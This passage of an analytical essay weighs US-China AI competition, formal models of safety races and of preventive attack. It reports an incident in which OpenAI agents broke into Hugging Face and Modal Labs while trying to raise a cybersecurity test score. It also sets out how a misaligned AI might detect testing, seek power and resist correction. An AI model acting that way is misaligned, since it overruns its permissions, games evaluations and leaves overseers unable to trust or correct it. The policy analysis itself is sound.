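|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year, as before reasoning models | 3.5 points | GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
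| 14 points a year, as since September 2024 | 8.2 points | GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 |
| 28 points a year, if progress doubled again | 16.3 points | o1 (December 2024) to GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) |

China could therefore stay seven months behind and still face a capability gap more than four times as large as in 2023. Reporting that "the gap is stable at seven months" would hide this growth.

The table assumes that both countries speed up together. Suppose instead that automated research doubles the American rate to 28 points a year while the Chinese rate stays at 14. After one year the gap nearly triples, from 8.2 points to 22.2. Measured in months, it grows only from 7 to 9.5, because American models reached China's year-end level two and a half months into the year. A planner who tracks only the gap in months would underestimate how much the capability gap has grown.

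This arithmetic is why some people believe a small lead could become decisive. As Amadori and colleagues describe their argument, once AI does most AI research, the better AI improves faster and the laggard can never catch up. They quote the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". The argument assumes that the leader's research speeds up while the follower's does not. Distillation, espionage and published research all weaken that assumption, while a large advantage in chips strengthens it. A score on an index also has no fixed military value, since twenty points might mean an unstoppable cyberweapon or only better legal work.

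### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks American interests largely invented the story that China is racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues add that the present contest lacks the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They compare this with past cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competition exaggerated a foreign threat. They also cite Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy whose 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* predicts "no winners, many losers" from an AI race.

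Chinese policy documents mostly support them. The State Council's 2017 AI plan sets an ambitious goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but it does not mention superintelligence. The council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is about using AI, and it aims for new intelligent devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, across fields such as industry, health care and public services.

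Those who see a race can point to Chinese companies' stated goals. Alibaba's chief executive said in 2025 that AGI was now the company's primary objective, and DeepSeek's founder has also named AGI as the goal. Amadori and colleagues count Alibaba among the firms explicitly pursuing superintelligence. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of strong Chinese developers against three American leaders, so the Chinese government would have many developers to draw on if it decided to race. But Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to compete fiercely, wrote in 2024 about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party mobilised, which implies that it had not yet done so.

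Much of this disagreement goes away once "racing" is defined. Several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and the Chinese state wants to lead in AI, but there is little public evidence of a state programme to reach superintelligence first. Chinese companies keep openly releasing the weights of models that are among their most capable, and Moonshot planned to do so with K3 within two weeks of its release. A government that expected the winner to dominate the world would be unlikely to allow that. A secret programme might leave no public documents, though, so it is better to watch for signs that are hard to hide, such as Beijing stopping the open releases, pooling several companies' chips under one project or keeping leading researchers from travelling.

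### The objection that adoption matters more than invention

The measures so far cover only the most advanced models. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares three industrial revolutions and finds that general-purpose technologies shift power by spreading across a whole economy over decades. The United States overtook Britain largely because it trained enough ordinary engineers to use new machinery across industries, even though it did not lead in every science. On this view, a seven-month lead at the frontier would matter little, and the country with the better technicians and institutions would gain most.

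The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, making useful products and adopting those products. Adoption moves only as fast as organisations can change their habits, rules and equipment. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings around it.

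If they are right, the gap in months may even overstate the American lead. China's AI Plus policy promotes adoption, and cheap open models make adoption easier. CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests. In September 2025, CAISI had already noted that DeepSeek was helping to drive a rapid rise in worldwide use of Chinese models.

Evidence from 2026 weakens the objection for AI research and cyberattacks. In AI research, the inventors are also the users, and OpenAI's researchers changed their daily work within a year, with no outside customers to persuade or factories to rebuild. In cyberattacks, every hacker can get an open-weight model the day it is released, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the governments' tests. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that defenders can adopt the same tools, and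 that OpenAI's agents still fail at most of the harder coding. The objection remains strong for armies and economies, where buying equipment and training people take years. A planner should expect AI to change the balance in hacking well before it does so in shipbuilding.

### Whether each trend feeds the other

The previous section proposed a test for whether AI development and the rivalry reinforce each other. If they do, AI development should respond to the state of the rivalry, and the rivalry should respond to advances in AI.

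American leaders use the rivalry to argue for developing AI faster. When President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion private plan for data centres, in January 2025, he named China as a competitor. Rendall and colleagues note that the administration cites the risk of losing ground when it opposes regulation, and that its policy is to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". But people who wanted lighter rules or more money might have wanted them even without the rivalry, and competition with China is a convenient argument for both. Whether the pressure also makes developers less careful is a separate question.

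The pace of AI progress shows no sign of rising or falling with tensions between the US and China. Epoch AI's record rose at much the same rate through the tariff war of spring 2025, the truce that autumn and the Beijing summit of May 2026. The only clear change in pace came with a technical advance, reasoning models. This suggests that diplomacy has no quick effect on progress, but it doesn't rule out a slow one, because data centres that investors approve in a tense year may not lead to better models until several years later.

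The evidence for influence in the other direction is better. By Gul's account, DeepSeek's success in early 2025 wiped $1 trillion off American technology shares. The response to K3 was quicker and more political, and within weeks the Chinese advance had produced a new grievance between the American and Chinese governments. Within a week of K3's release on July 16, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described American policy as at a crossroads, and the British and American governments had published their joint test. Kratsios's accusation followed, and by late November Ahmed was writing of a crackdown on distillation.

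US chip controls do not always follow advances in AI. Washington imposed its first sweeping controls on AI chips in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT's release did not prompt them. It later allowed sales of the H200 even though Chinese models had improved greatly. AI advances seem able to sour relations quickly, but whether Washington tightens or loosens its rules also depends on trade, lobbying and the president's wish for a deal. The evidence so far is consistent with AI progress strongly intensifying the rivalry and the rivalry speeding up AI progress more weakly and slowly, which is less than a full spiral.

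## How to estimate whether rivalry makes AI development less careful

American leaders cite competition with China when they argue for faster AI development, but a developer can hurry without cutting corners. Whether it cuts corners depends on how much being careful would slow it down and how badly it wants to avoid losing. Several researchers have built formal models of that choice. The models can't give a realistic probability of disaster, because nobody knows what numbers to put into them, but they help analysts work out which facts matter. What companies and governments did in 2025 and 2026 shows some of those facts.

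### A race in which care costs speed

Most of the later models build on one from 2013. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI:

1. Chance gives each team a capability, *c*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins.
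4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' safety levels make no difference.

A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

One unit of capability is the amount a team loses by going from no precautions to complete safety. If complete safety would delay a team by ten months, a lead of 0.2 units equals two months.

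Now suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and one leads by Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without tempting the laggard to overtake. To overtake, the laggard has to choose a safety level below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's level, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The laggard therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

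*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ / *e*

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, which is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5. The laggard could then win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3. Winning that way would be worth just under 0.3 to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, so it gains nothing by cutting its safety.

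Extra teams raise the chance of disaster because they shrink the expected gap between the top two. If enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

Teams that know more about each other's capabilities can also be more dangerous. In a model with two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities spread between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows anyone's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that sees a rival close behind knows that sacrificing a little safety will decide the race. This suggests that publishing measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models could increase the risk, though a later model partly reverses the result.

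### Why faster progress cuts both ways

Faster AI progress can change both the lead and the enmity. This table gives the leader's safety level for two values of each.

| | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Lead 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

If China stays the same number of months behind, doubling the rate of progress doubles the American lead in capability. At enmity 0.4, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 would allow complete safety. But faster progress also makes winning more valuable, because each side has more reason to think that the winner will dominate. If this raised enmity from 0.4 to 1, safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.4 despite the larger lead. Safety improves only if the lead grows proportionally more than enmity.

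Even the benefit of the larger lead is doubtful. If a set of safety tests takes six weeks, the leader gives up twice as much capability by running them when progress is twice as fast. Its lead has also doubled, so it can be no more careful than before. A faster pace helps only if safety work speeds up too, for instance because AI systems do some of it.

### What later models changed

In the original model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. In their version, a state that is ahead by *k* after paying for its precautions wins with probability

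*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *k*))

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. With *k* at 0.2, the state in front wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and 98% if *m* is 20. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners buys little, so states mostly don't bother. As it rises without limit, the model returns to lead divided by enmity.

The result therefore depends on decisiveness (*m*), which is how reliably a small advantage wins. In the paper's illustration, letting states see each other's capabilities is riskier than secrecy only if *m* is above about 6. Below that, openness is safer, because states that find they are far apart in capability compete less.

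Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that states will see a race as decisive when they expect research to move fast. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had converged, and the American government was spending heavily on a secret programme. It later tested the bomb even though some of its scientists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The case fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because the physicists had calculated that ignition was very unlikely, and a world war would have made any government hurry.

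Another of their changes, counting the losers' carelessness as well as the winner's, matters more for AI because companies release many risky systems before anyone wins. If both sides contribute equally to the danger, enmity is 1, and neither side knows its capability, each side chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered. This is because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit.

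RAND's model has just two speeds. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between baseline development and an accelerated version that neglects risk. The first to build AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. A country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of winning, which is less than half. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c*. Accelerating against a cautious rival pays whenever

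(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and the cautious country has a 30% chance of winning. The left side is then 1.6. If the shared cost is below 1.6, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma in which both accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did. If the cost is above 1.6, mutual caution is also stable, but each country still has to trust the other to choose it.

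This result assumes that both countries face the full danger as soon as either one accelerates. A country whose rival is already accelerating therefore can't reduce the danger by holding back and only hurts its own chances. If a second reckless developer added to the danger, holding back might still be worthwhile, and Abraham and colleagues list this among the changes that could alter their conclusions.

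They also consider a race with many rounds, in which countries earn returns from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Suppose the gain from accelerating exceeds the shared cost by 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, caution is stable as long as it earns at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating would. If the chance is 50%, caution has to earn at least 1 more, nine times as much. The same rivalry therefore weakens caution more when AGI seems close, which is one way rivalry and rapid AI progress could interact.

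Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, models the rivalry as a series of games, adding dangers one at a time. In the first game, cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the United States and China sabotage each other instead. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only after Root adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse or AI with the wrong goals, so it depends on both governments taking those risks into account. Abraham and colleagues find that repeated play can support restraint, but Root finds that it worsens competition, so long experience of each other may not calm the two countries.

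*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches the most optimistic conclusion, that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve each state's own interest. In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses removes the danger completely and can still win later. The crucial variable is *C*, the harm from losing control relative to the benefit of a safe victory. Armstrong and colleagues treated a disaster as no worse than the worst possible defeat, but in this model it can be many times worse.

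For two evenly matched states, a prize that goes entirely to the winner and little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give two thresholds for *C*. Pausing is the better choice above about 1.6 if the other state pauses, but only above about 8.9 if the other state races. Between those values, both might pause or both might race, depending on trust.

Even when one state has a clear lead, the other may still race. Suppose one state would win 95% of the time if both were equally careful. The leader would pause whatever its rival did, but the laggard would race unless *C* was above about 3.9, because racing would raise its chance of winning from 5% to 19%. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Stafford and others that similarly implies that a larger gap between the players makes the race riskier when enmity is high.

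The result also depends on the 15% risk from racing. At 5%, two equal states would need a *C* of about 2.9 before a joint pause became stable. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of *C* are rising, but most of their evidence consists of open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes from 2023 and 2024. Rendall and colleagues write that the current American administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right goals. The two papers share an author, Leonard Dung, and two of the moratorium paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

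### Loss of control as a third danger

These models represent the disaster only as a number, but Rendall and colleagues describe three forms it might take. One is losing the race, which would harm one country. Another is a war over a shift in power, which would be a familiar kind of catastrophe. The third is that humanity loses control of the AI, which would harm the winner as much as the loser. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could put itself at the top of a world hierarchy, but an AI that had escaped control might take that place instead.

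The argument starts from the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers train AI by rewarding good behaviour, which shows them what a system does but not why. A system that behaves well in training could behave differently in use, and recent systems can often detect when they are being tested. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and resources, so a badly aligned superintelligence would have reasons to seek both and to resist correction.

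A race makes AI development less careful in several ways. Developers who don't worry about safety can build AGI faster, which gives them an advantage. Racing leaves less time for alignment research and draws people and money away from it. It also encourages secrecy and makes joint safety research between the United States and China harder. With enough developers, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everybody. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

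They cite Miles Brundage's essay *Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster*, from the RAND collection, among other sources for the claim that competition could loosen restraints, in markets as well as in arms races. They also quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. That attitude would be an enmity above 1 in the 2013 model, which doesn't cover such values.

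Each step of this argument is uncertain. Hurrying plausibly makes AI less safe, but nobody knows how likely unsafe AI is to escape control. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but AI could seek power without taking over. James Fearon questions how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that we are assumed to be unable to conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were once hard to conceive of too. That is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses the danger, but it doesn't help estimate its size.

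Leopold Aschenbrenner used the same danger as an argument for racing, writing in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it to get safety right. The leader in the 2013 model uses its whole lead for precautions, but it does so because it believes the disaster could happen and knows how likely it is. Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would use its lead this way.

### What companies and governments have done

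Anthropic provides the clearest recent case of a developer choosing care over speed. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the announcement, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the key passage. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

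The delay seems to have gained very little time, since one company's delay does not slow the others. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate comes from a model of future progress, so the exact number of days deserves little trust, but even a result several times larger would be short.

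A recurring delay might do more. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two.

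OpenAI has also paused training, but only after an accident in which its AI agents broke into the companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions, and that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

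Both pauses are evidence against the idea that competition always makes developers less careful. Anthropic's is especially hard to explain by the ratio of lead to enmity alone, because it came four months after Kimi K3 had narrowed China's gap with the US. Perhaps Anthropic came to think a disaster was more likely, or would be more harmful, as its models improved. Some of the care may have come from competition, because securing a model's weights also makes them harder for rivals to steal.

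There are documented cases in which people gave China as a reason to reject a safeguard:

- After the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute replied that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues cite this as typical of the objections to a moratorium.
- In September 2026, amid calls for a slowdown, President Trump insisted that the United States was leading China and would continue to do so, in line with the administration's case against regulation.
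- Amodei himself rejects a complete halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", in a passage that Lifland quotes.

All three are arguments against new limits. None is evidence that a close Chinese competitor led a company to drop a safety test it already used. Governments also weaken safeguards for reasons unrelated to China. In early 2025 an American cost-cutting drive targeted all probationary federal employees. According to Rendall and colleagues, this meant dismissing most of those who worked on AI, including AI safety.

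There is less evidence about Chinese developers. In the 2013 model, the developer that is behind takes fewer precautions than the leader (0.3 against 0.5 in the example with enmity 0.4). Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the British and American governments' tests, which fits that prediction. But a company that releases its weights has little control over how people use them, whether or not it is racing the United States.

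### Whether the pressure comes from companies or countries

Competition between companies explains most of this conduct at least as well as rivalry between states does. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) describes the race to the bottom as "spurred by commercial incentives". Fudan University, summarising one proposal for a pause, writes that a single laboratory could not pause alone because its market competitors would overtake it. The 1,386 AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) wrote that "each company—and country" is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They are well placed to know about the pressure, but their statement doesn't separate the effect of commercial competition from that of rivalry between states.

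The 2013 model can help to separate them if each rival has its own lead and its own enmity. The leader then has to satisfy every rival's condition, so the lowest value of lead divided by enmity sets its safety level. Suppose that complete safety would take ten months. The nearest American competitor is two months behind with an enmity of 0.4, and the nearest Chinese one is eight months behind with an enmity of 1. (The numbers are invented, although the two gaps fit Amodei's description.)

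| | Safety the leader can afford |
|---|---|
| Against the American competitor | 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 |
| Against the Chinese competitor | 0.8 / 1 = 0.8 |

Competition from the American competitor limits safety to 0.5, and would do so even if the Chinese company disappeared. If American companies agreed to slow down together, or a law made them, safety could rise to 0.8, at which point Chinese competition would become the limiting factor. It would also become the limiting factor if China's lag fell below five months, which is about how far Kimi K3 was behind the American trend line.

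The state rivalry could still be doing harm in this example by preventing the American agreement. People used China this way in the three cases above. This would be an effect of rivalry on safety even if no engineer skipped a test because of China. The size of the effect is hard to judge because companies that dislike regulation would oppose it anyway. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports similar suspicion of the companies that call for restraint. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that Anthropic's earlier proposal for a global mechanism to slow AI was "a genuine call to slow down".

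The assumption that complete safety takes ten months matters even more than the size of the lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. If complete safety took five years, an eight-month lead over China would allow a safety level of only 0.13, however well American companies cooperated. Getting close to complete safety would then require an agreement with Beijing. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown could probably make the risk very small, which would require alignment to take much less time. How long safety takes is a technical question that can't be settled with intelligence about China.

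Better evidence about motives would be fairly easy to collect. Regulators could require developers to record each safety test they shorten or skip, the reason, and the competitor they had in mind. If developers almost always named American companies, easing relations with China would do little for safety in the short run. If they shortened tests after strong Chinese releases but not after American ones, we would have much stronger evidence than we do now that the rivalry directly makes them less careful.

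## How to estimate the risk of a preventive attack

Careful development would not remove the danger of war, because a government might attack its rival's AI programme for fear that the AI would work as intended and make the rival far stronger. To estimate the chance of such an attack, an analyst needs to understand why states fight to prevent a future loss of power, and to judge whether AI could shift enough power between two nuclear-armed countries to matter.

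### Why a state might attack before it weakens

War between far-sighted governments is hard to explain, because it destroys things they could have shared. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives the example of a country with an 80% chance of beating its neighbour. The two could divide what they are disputing roughly 80 to 20, and both would avoid the losses of fighting.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two reasons why rational states might fight instead of agreeing how to divide what they dispute. Each side may know things about its own strength and resolve that it has reason to misrepresent, so they can't agree on a division. Or there may be a division that suits both, but neither can trust the other to keep to it. This second reason, called the commitment problem, is the one behind preventive war.

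Fearon's model has a rising state and a declining one. In each period they divide something they both want, such as influence over East Asia, and having all of it is worth 1 per period. Each state values the next period at a fraction *d* of the present one, so having everything forever is worth 1 / (1 − *d*). The winner of a war takes everything from then on. The rising state would win a war now with probability *p*₁ and a later one with probability *p*₂. Fighting reduces the declining state's payoff by *c*, measured in the same units.

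The declining state can then compare its options:

1. Fighting now is worth (1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *d*) − *c*.
2. If it waits, the rising state will later demand as much as it can get without provoking a war. That leaves the declining state with exactly what a later war would bring, (1 − *p*₂) / (1 − *d*) − *c*.
3. The most the rising state can offer in return for waiting is everything in the first period, which is worth 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + *d* × [(1 − *p*₂) / (1 − *d*) − *c*].

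The declining state attacks if fighting now is worth more than waiting. Multiplying both values by 1 − *d* and rearranging gives

*d* × *p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c* × (1 − *d*)²

The left side increases with the expected shift in power, and the right side with the losses from war. The commitment problem arises in the second step, because the declining state cannot rely on any promise of a larger share later.

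### Four worked cases

This example uses invented numbers. Each period lasts five years, so if a state discounts the future by a tenth each year, *d* is about 0.6. The rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war now, which would grow to 35% after a slow shift in power or 65% after a fast one. With lower stakes, the declining state's losses from fighting equal 0.8 of the value at stake in one period, but if the stakes are twice as high, the same losses equal only 0.4 of that value.

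| | Lower stakes (right side 0.128) | Higher stakes (right side 0.064) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow shift (left side −0.09) | No attack | No attack |
| Fast shift (left side 0.09) | No attack | Attack |

In the one case that leads to war, fighting now is worth 1.35 to the declining state and waiting is worth at most 1.285. With lower stakes, fighting is worth 0.95 and waiting up to 1.045, so the state waits. Rapid AI progress could cause the fast shift in power, and an intense rivalry could raise the stakes. Both are needed to pass the threshold at which the state attacks.

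The cost of a nuclear war can outweigh any loss of power. With *d* at 0.6, having everything forever is worth 2.5. If a nuclear war cost the declining state 20, fighting now would be worth about −18, while giving up everything without a fight would be worth zero, so no shift in power, however fast, would justify an attack. (The formula stops working at such costs. It holds only while *p*₂ + *c*(1 − *d*) is at most 1, because beyond that point the declining state would not fight later, whatever the rising state took.) To attack, leaders in Washington or Beijing would have to expect to escape nuclear retaliation, choose something much smaller than all-out war, or believe that losing the race would be about as bad as a nuclear war.

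*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed that the same mechanism works well beyond this model. The side that is temporarily stronger could fight and lock in some share of what is in dispute. To prevent that, the weaker side has to promise it at least as much over time. If the shift in power is large and rapid enough, the weaker side is certain to want to break that promise once it has grown strong. The stronger side foresees this and fights before it loses its advantage.

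Powell also finds this pattern in pre-emptive attacks, where the shift is in the advantage of striking first, and in disputes over things that confer bargaining power. Advanced chips are a good example of the latter. If Beijing accepted tighter chip controls in return for a calmer relationship, it would have weaker AI, and so less bargaining power, in the next dispute. This can make a concession hard to accept even when it looks small.

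### Uncertainty and smaller attacks

The model's largest omission is uncertainty about the shift in power. In the model, both states know *p*₂ in advance, but no real government knows what its rival's AI can do today, let alone in five years. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro address this in *Known Unknowns* (2014), which Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* introduces to general readers. They point out that large, fast shifts in power usually come from a decision to arm rather than from economic growth. If a rival could see a state make that decision, its threat to attack would deter the state from arming. But if the decision can stay hidden, the state may try to arm in secret, and the rival may attack on suspicion alone.

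Debs and Monteiro's example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was meant to end a weapons programme that did not exist. Their model also implies that the more effective a preventive war would be, the more likely it is to hit a state that was not arming, because the threat of war has already deterred the states that might have armed. This mistake could also happen with AI. Data centres that serve customers look much like data centres that train a military system, so Washington could not easily tell whether China had a secret programme.

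The model also treats war as a single, decisive act. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, describes many more options in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A state could fire missiles at data centres, chip factories or power lines. It could also corrupt a model through a cyberattack, sabotage equipment, or threaten or kill researchers. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, though as part of a wider conflict with the United States and not to hold back American AI.

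These options differ greatly in the resources and risks they involve and in what they could achieve. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticizes MAIM, the proposal to deter bids for superintelligence by threatening sabotage. It argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about the other side's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Those are good reasons to doubt that either country would launch an open strike, but weaker reasons to doubt that it would attempt sabotage. Mueller notes that a state has little reason not to try an attack if it would lose almost nothing by trying, even at very poor odds. A state that is losing the race might also accept retaliation in kind, since it would be giving up a weaker AI industry to damage a stronger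 one.

### The RAND study

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied this tradition of research to AGI. Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the final version of the study:

- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power;
- how well different preventive strategies would work;
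- what those strategies would cost;
- how inevitable leaders think a conflict with the rival is, counting coercive demands as well as war.

The first and third correspond roughly to the probabilities and the cost in Fearon's model. The second is absent from that model, where any war settles the matter for good. The fourth relaxes the model's assumption that a rising state always takes everything it can, since real governments don't expect that of every rising power.

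Burdette and Demelash then examined three scenarios for preventive military action. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings but compares the chances of preventive "attacks", which can be much smaller than the preventive "war" considered in the working paper.

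The second finding goes against the usual American worry that a desperate China would attack in response to an American lead. The bargaining model provides one possible reason. Suppose a rival's chance of winning a war is about to rise by 30 percentage points, and *d* is still 0.6.

| | Rival's chance now | Rival's chance later | Left side of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laggard faces a leader pulling away | 50% | 80% | −0.02 |
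| A monopolist faces a follower catching up | 10% | 40% | 0.14 |

In the earlier table, the monopolist would attack at both levels of stakes and the laggard at neither. A state that is very strong today has a larger advantage to lock in by fighting. The monopolist would also know what AGI can do, because it would already have it, and it might have better tools for crippling the follower's programme. If this reasoning is right, an American government might face the strongest temptation to attack when it had won the race and felt safest.

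A planner needs a number, though, and "low" can cover very different ones. A 0.1% annual chance of war adds up to about 1% over a decade, while a 2% annual chance adds up to about 18%, and many people would call both annual figures low. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* starts from the same theory and concludes that the risk is significant, but it doesn't give a figure either, so the two assessments may be closer than they sound.

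The RAND finding also depends on what leaders believe. In the final version, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, infers that if AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, states will feel they have time to catch up, and the risk will fall.

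### Gradual and abrupt gains

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, develop that contrast. Theirs is an OpenAI paper, based partly on interviews with American national security leaders. They imagine two countries. One leads in AI and can either race ahead or agree to preserve rough parity. The other is permanently behind and can either try to hobble the leader's AI or wait. (They call the attack "preemptive", but it would normally be preventive in the sense used here.)

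If AI improves smoothly as countries put more resources into it, the country that is behind has no strong reason to attack, because it would lose by attacking and waiting would not bring an unacceptable loss. If capability jumps, so that a small lead quickly becomes decisive, waiting could harm that country more than a war would, which gives it a much stronger incentive to attack. The leader wants to keep its lead in both cases, because AI is useful even to a country with no enemies.

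Pruet and colleagues add an intermediate case, "spiky AI", which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas and fits recent evidence best. Epoch AI's index has risen steadily since late 2024, which looks like gradual progress, but Kimi K3 was far behind the leading models at cyberattacks while it beat them at web design. A country could suddenly become vulnerable to cyberattacks even if the overall gap hardly changed.

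Steady progress on tests can also produce sudden changes in what a military can do. Pruet and colleagues illustrate this with planning. Some operations contain traps, moves that look attractive until one thinks far enough ahead. Suppose the most useful traps in a logistics campaign are ten decisions deep. A planning system that goes from looking eight decisions ahead to looking nine ahead gains little, but at ten it can set all those traps against an opponent who can't see them.

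This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the second country is permanently behind, which may not be true of China. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, copy what it can and then put the technology to better use. A country with that strategy would gain more from spying on American laboratories than from sabotaging them. The incentive to attack would return if Chinese leaders concluded that copying no longer worked, for instance because American companies had stopped releasing their best models.

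### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

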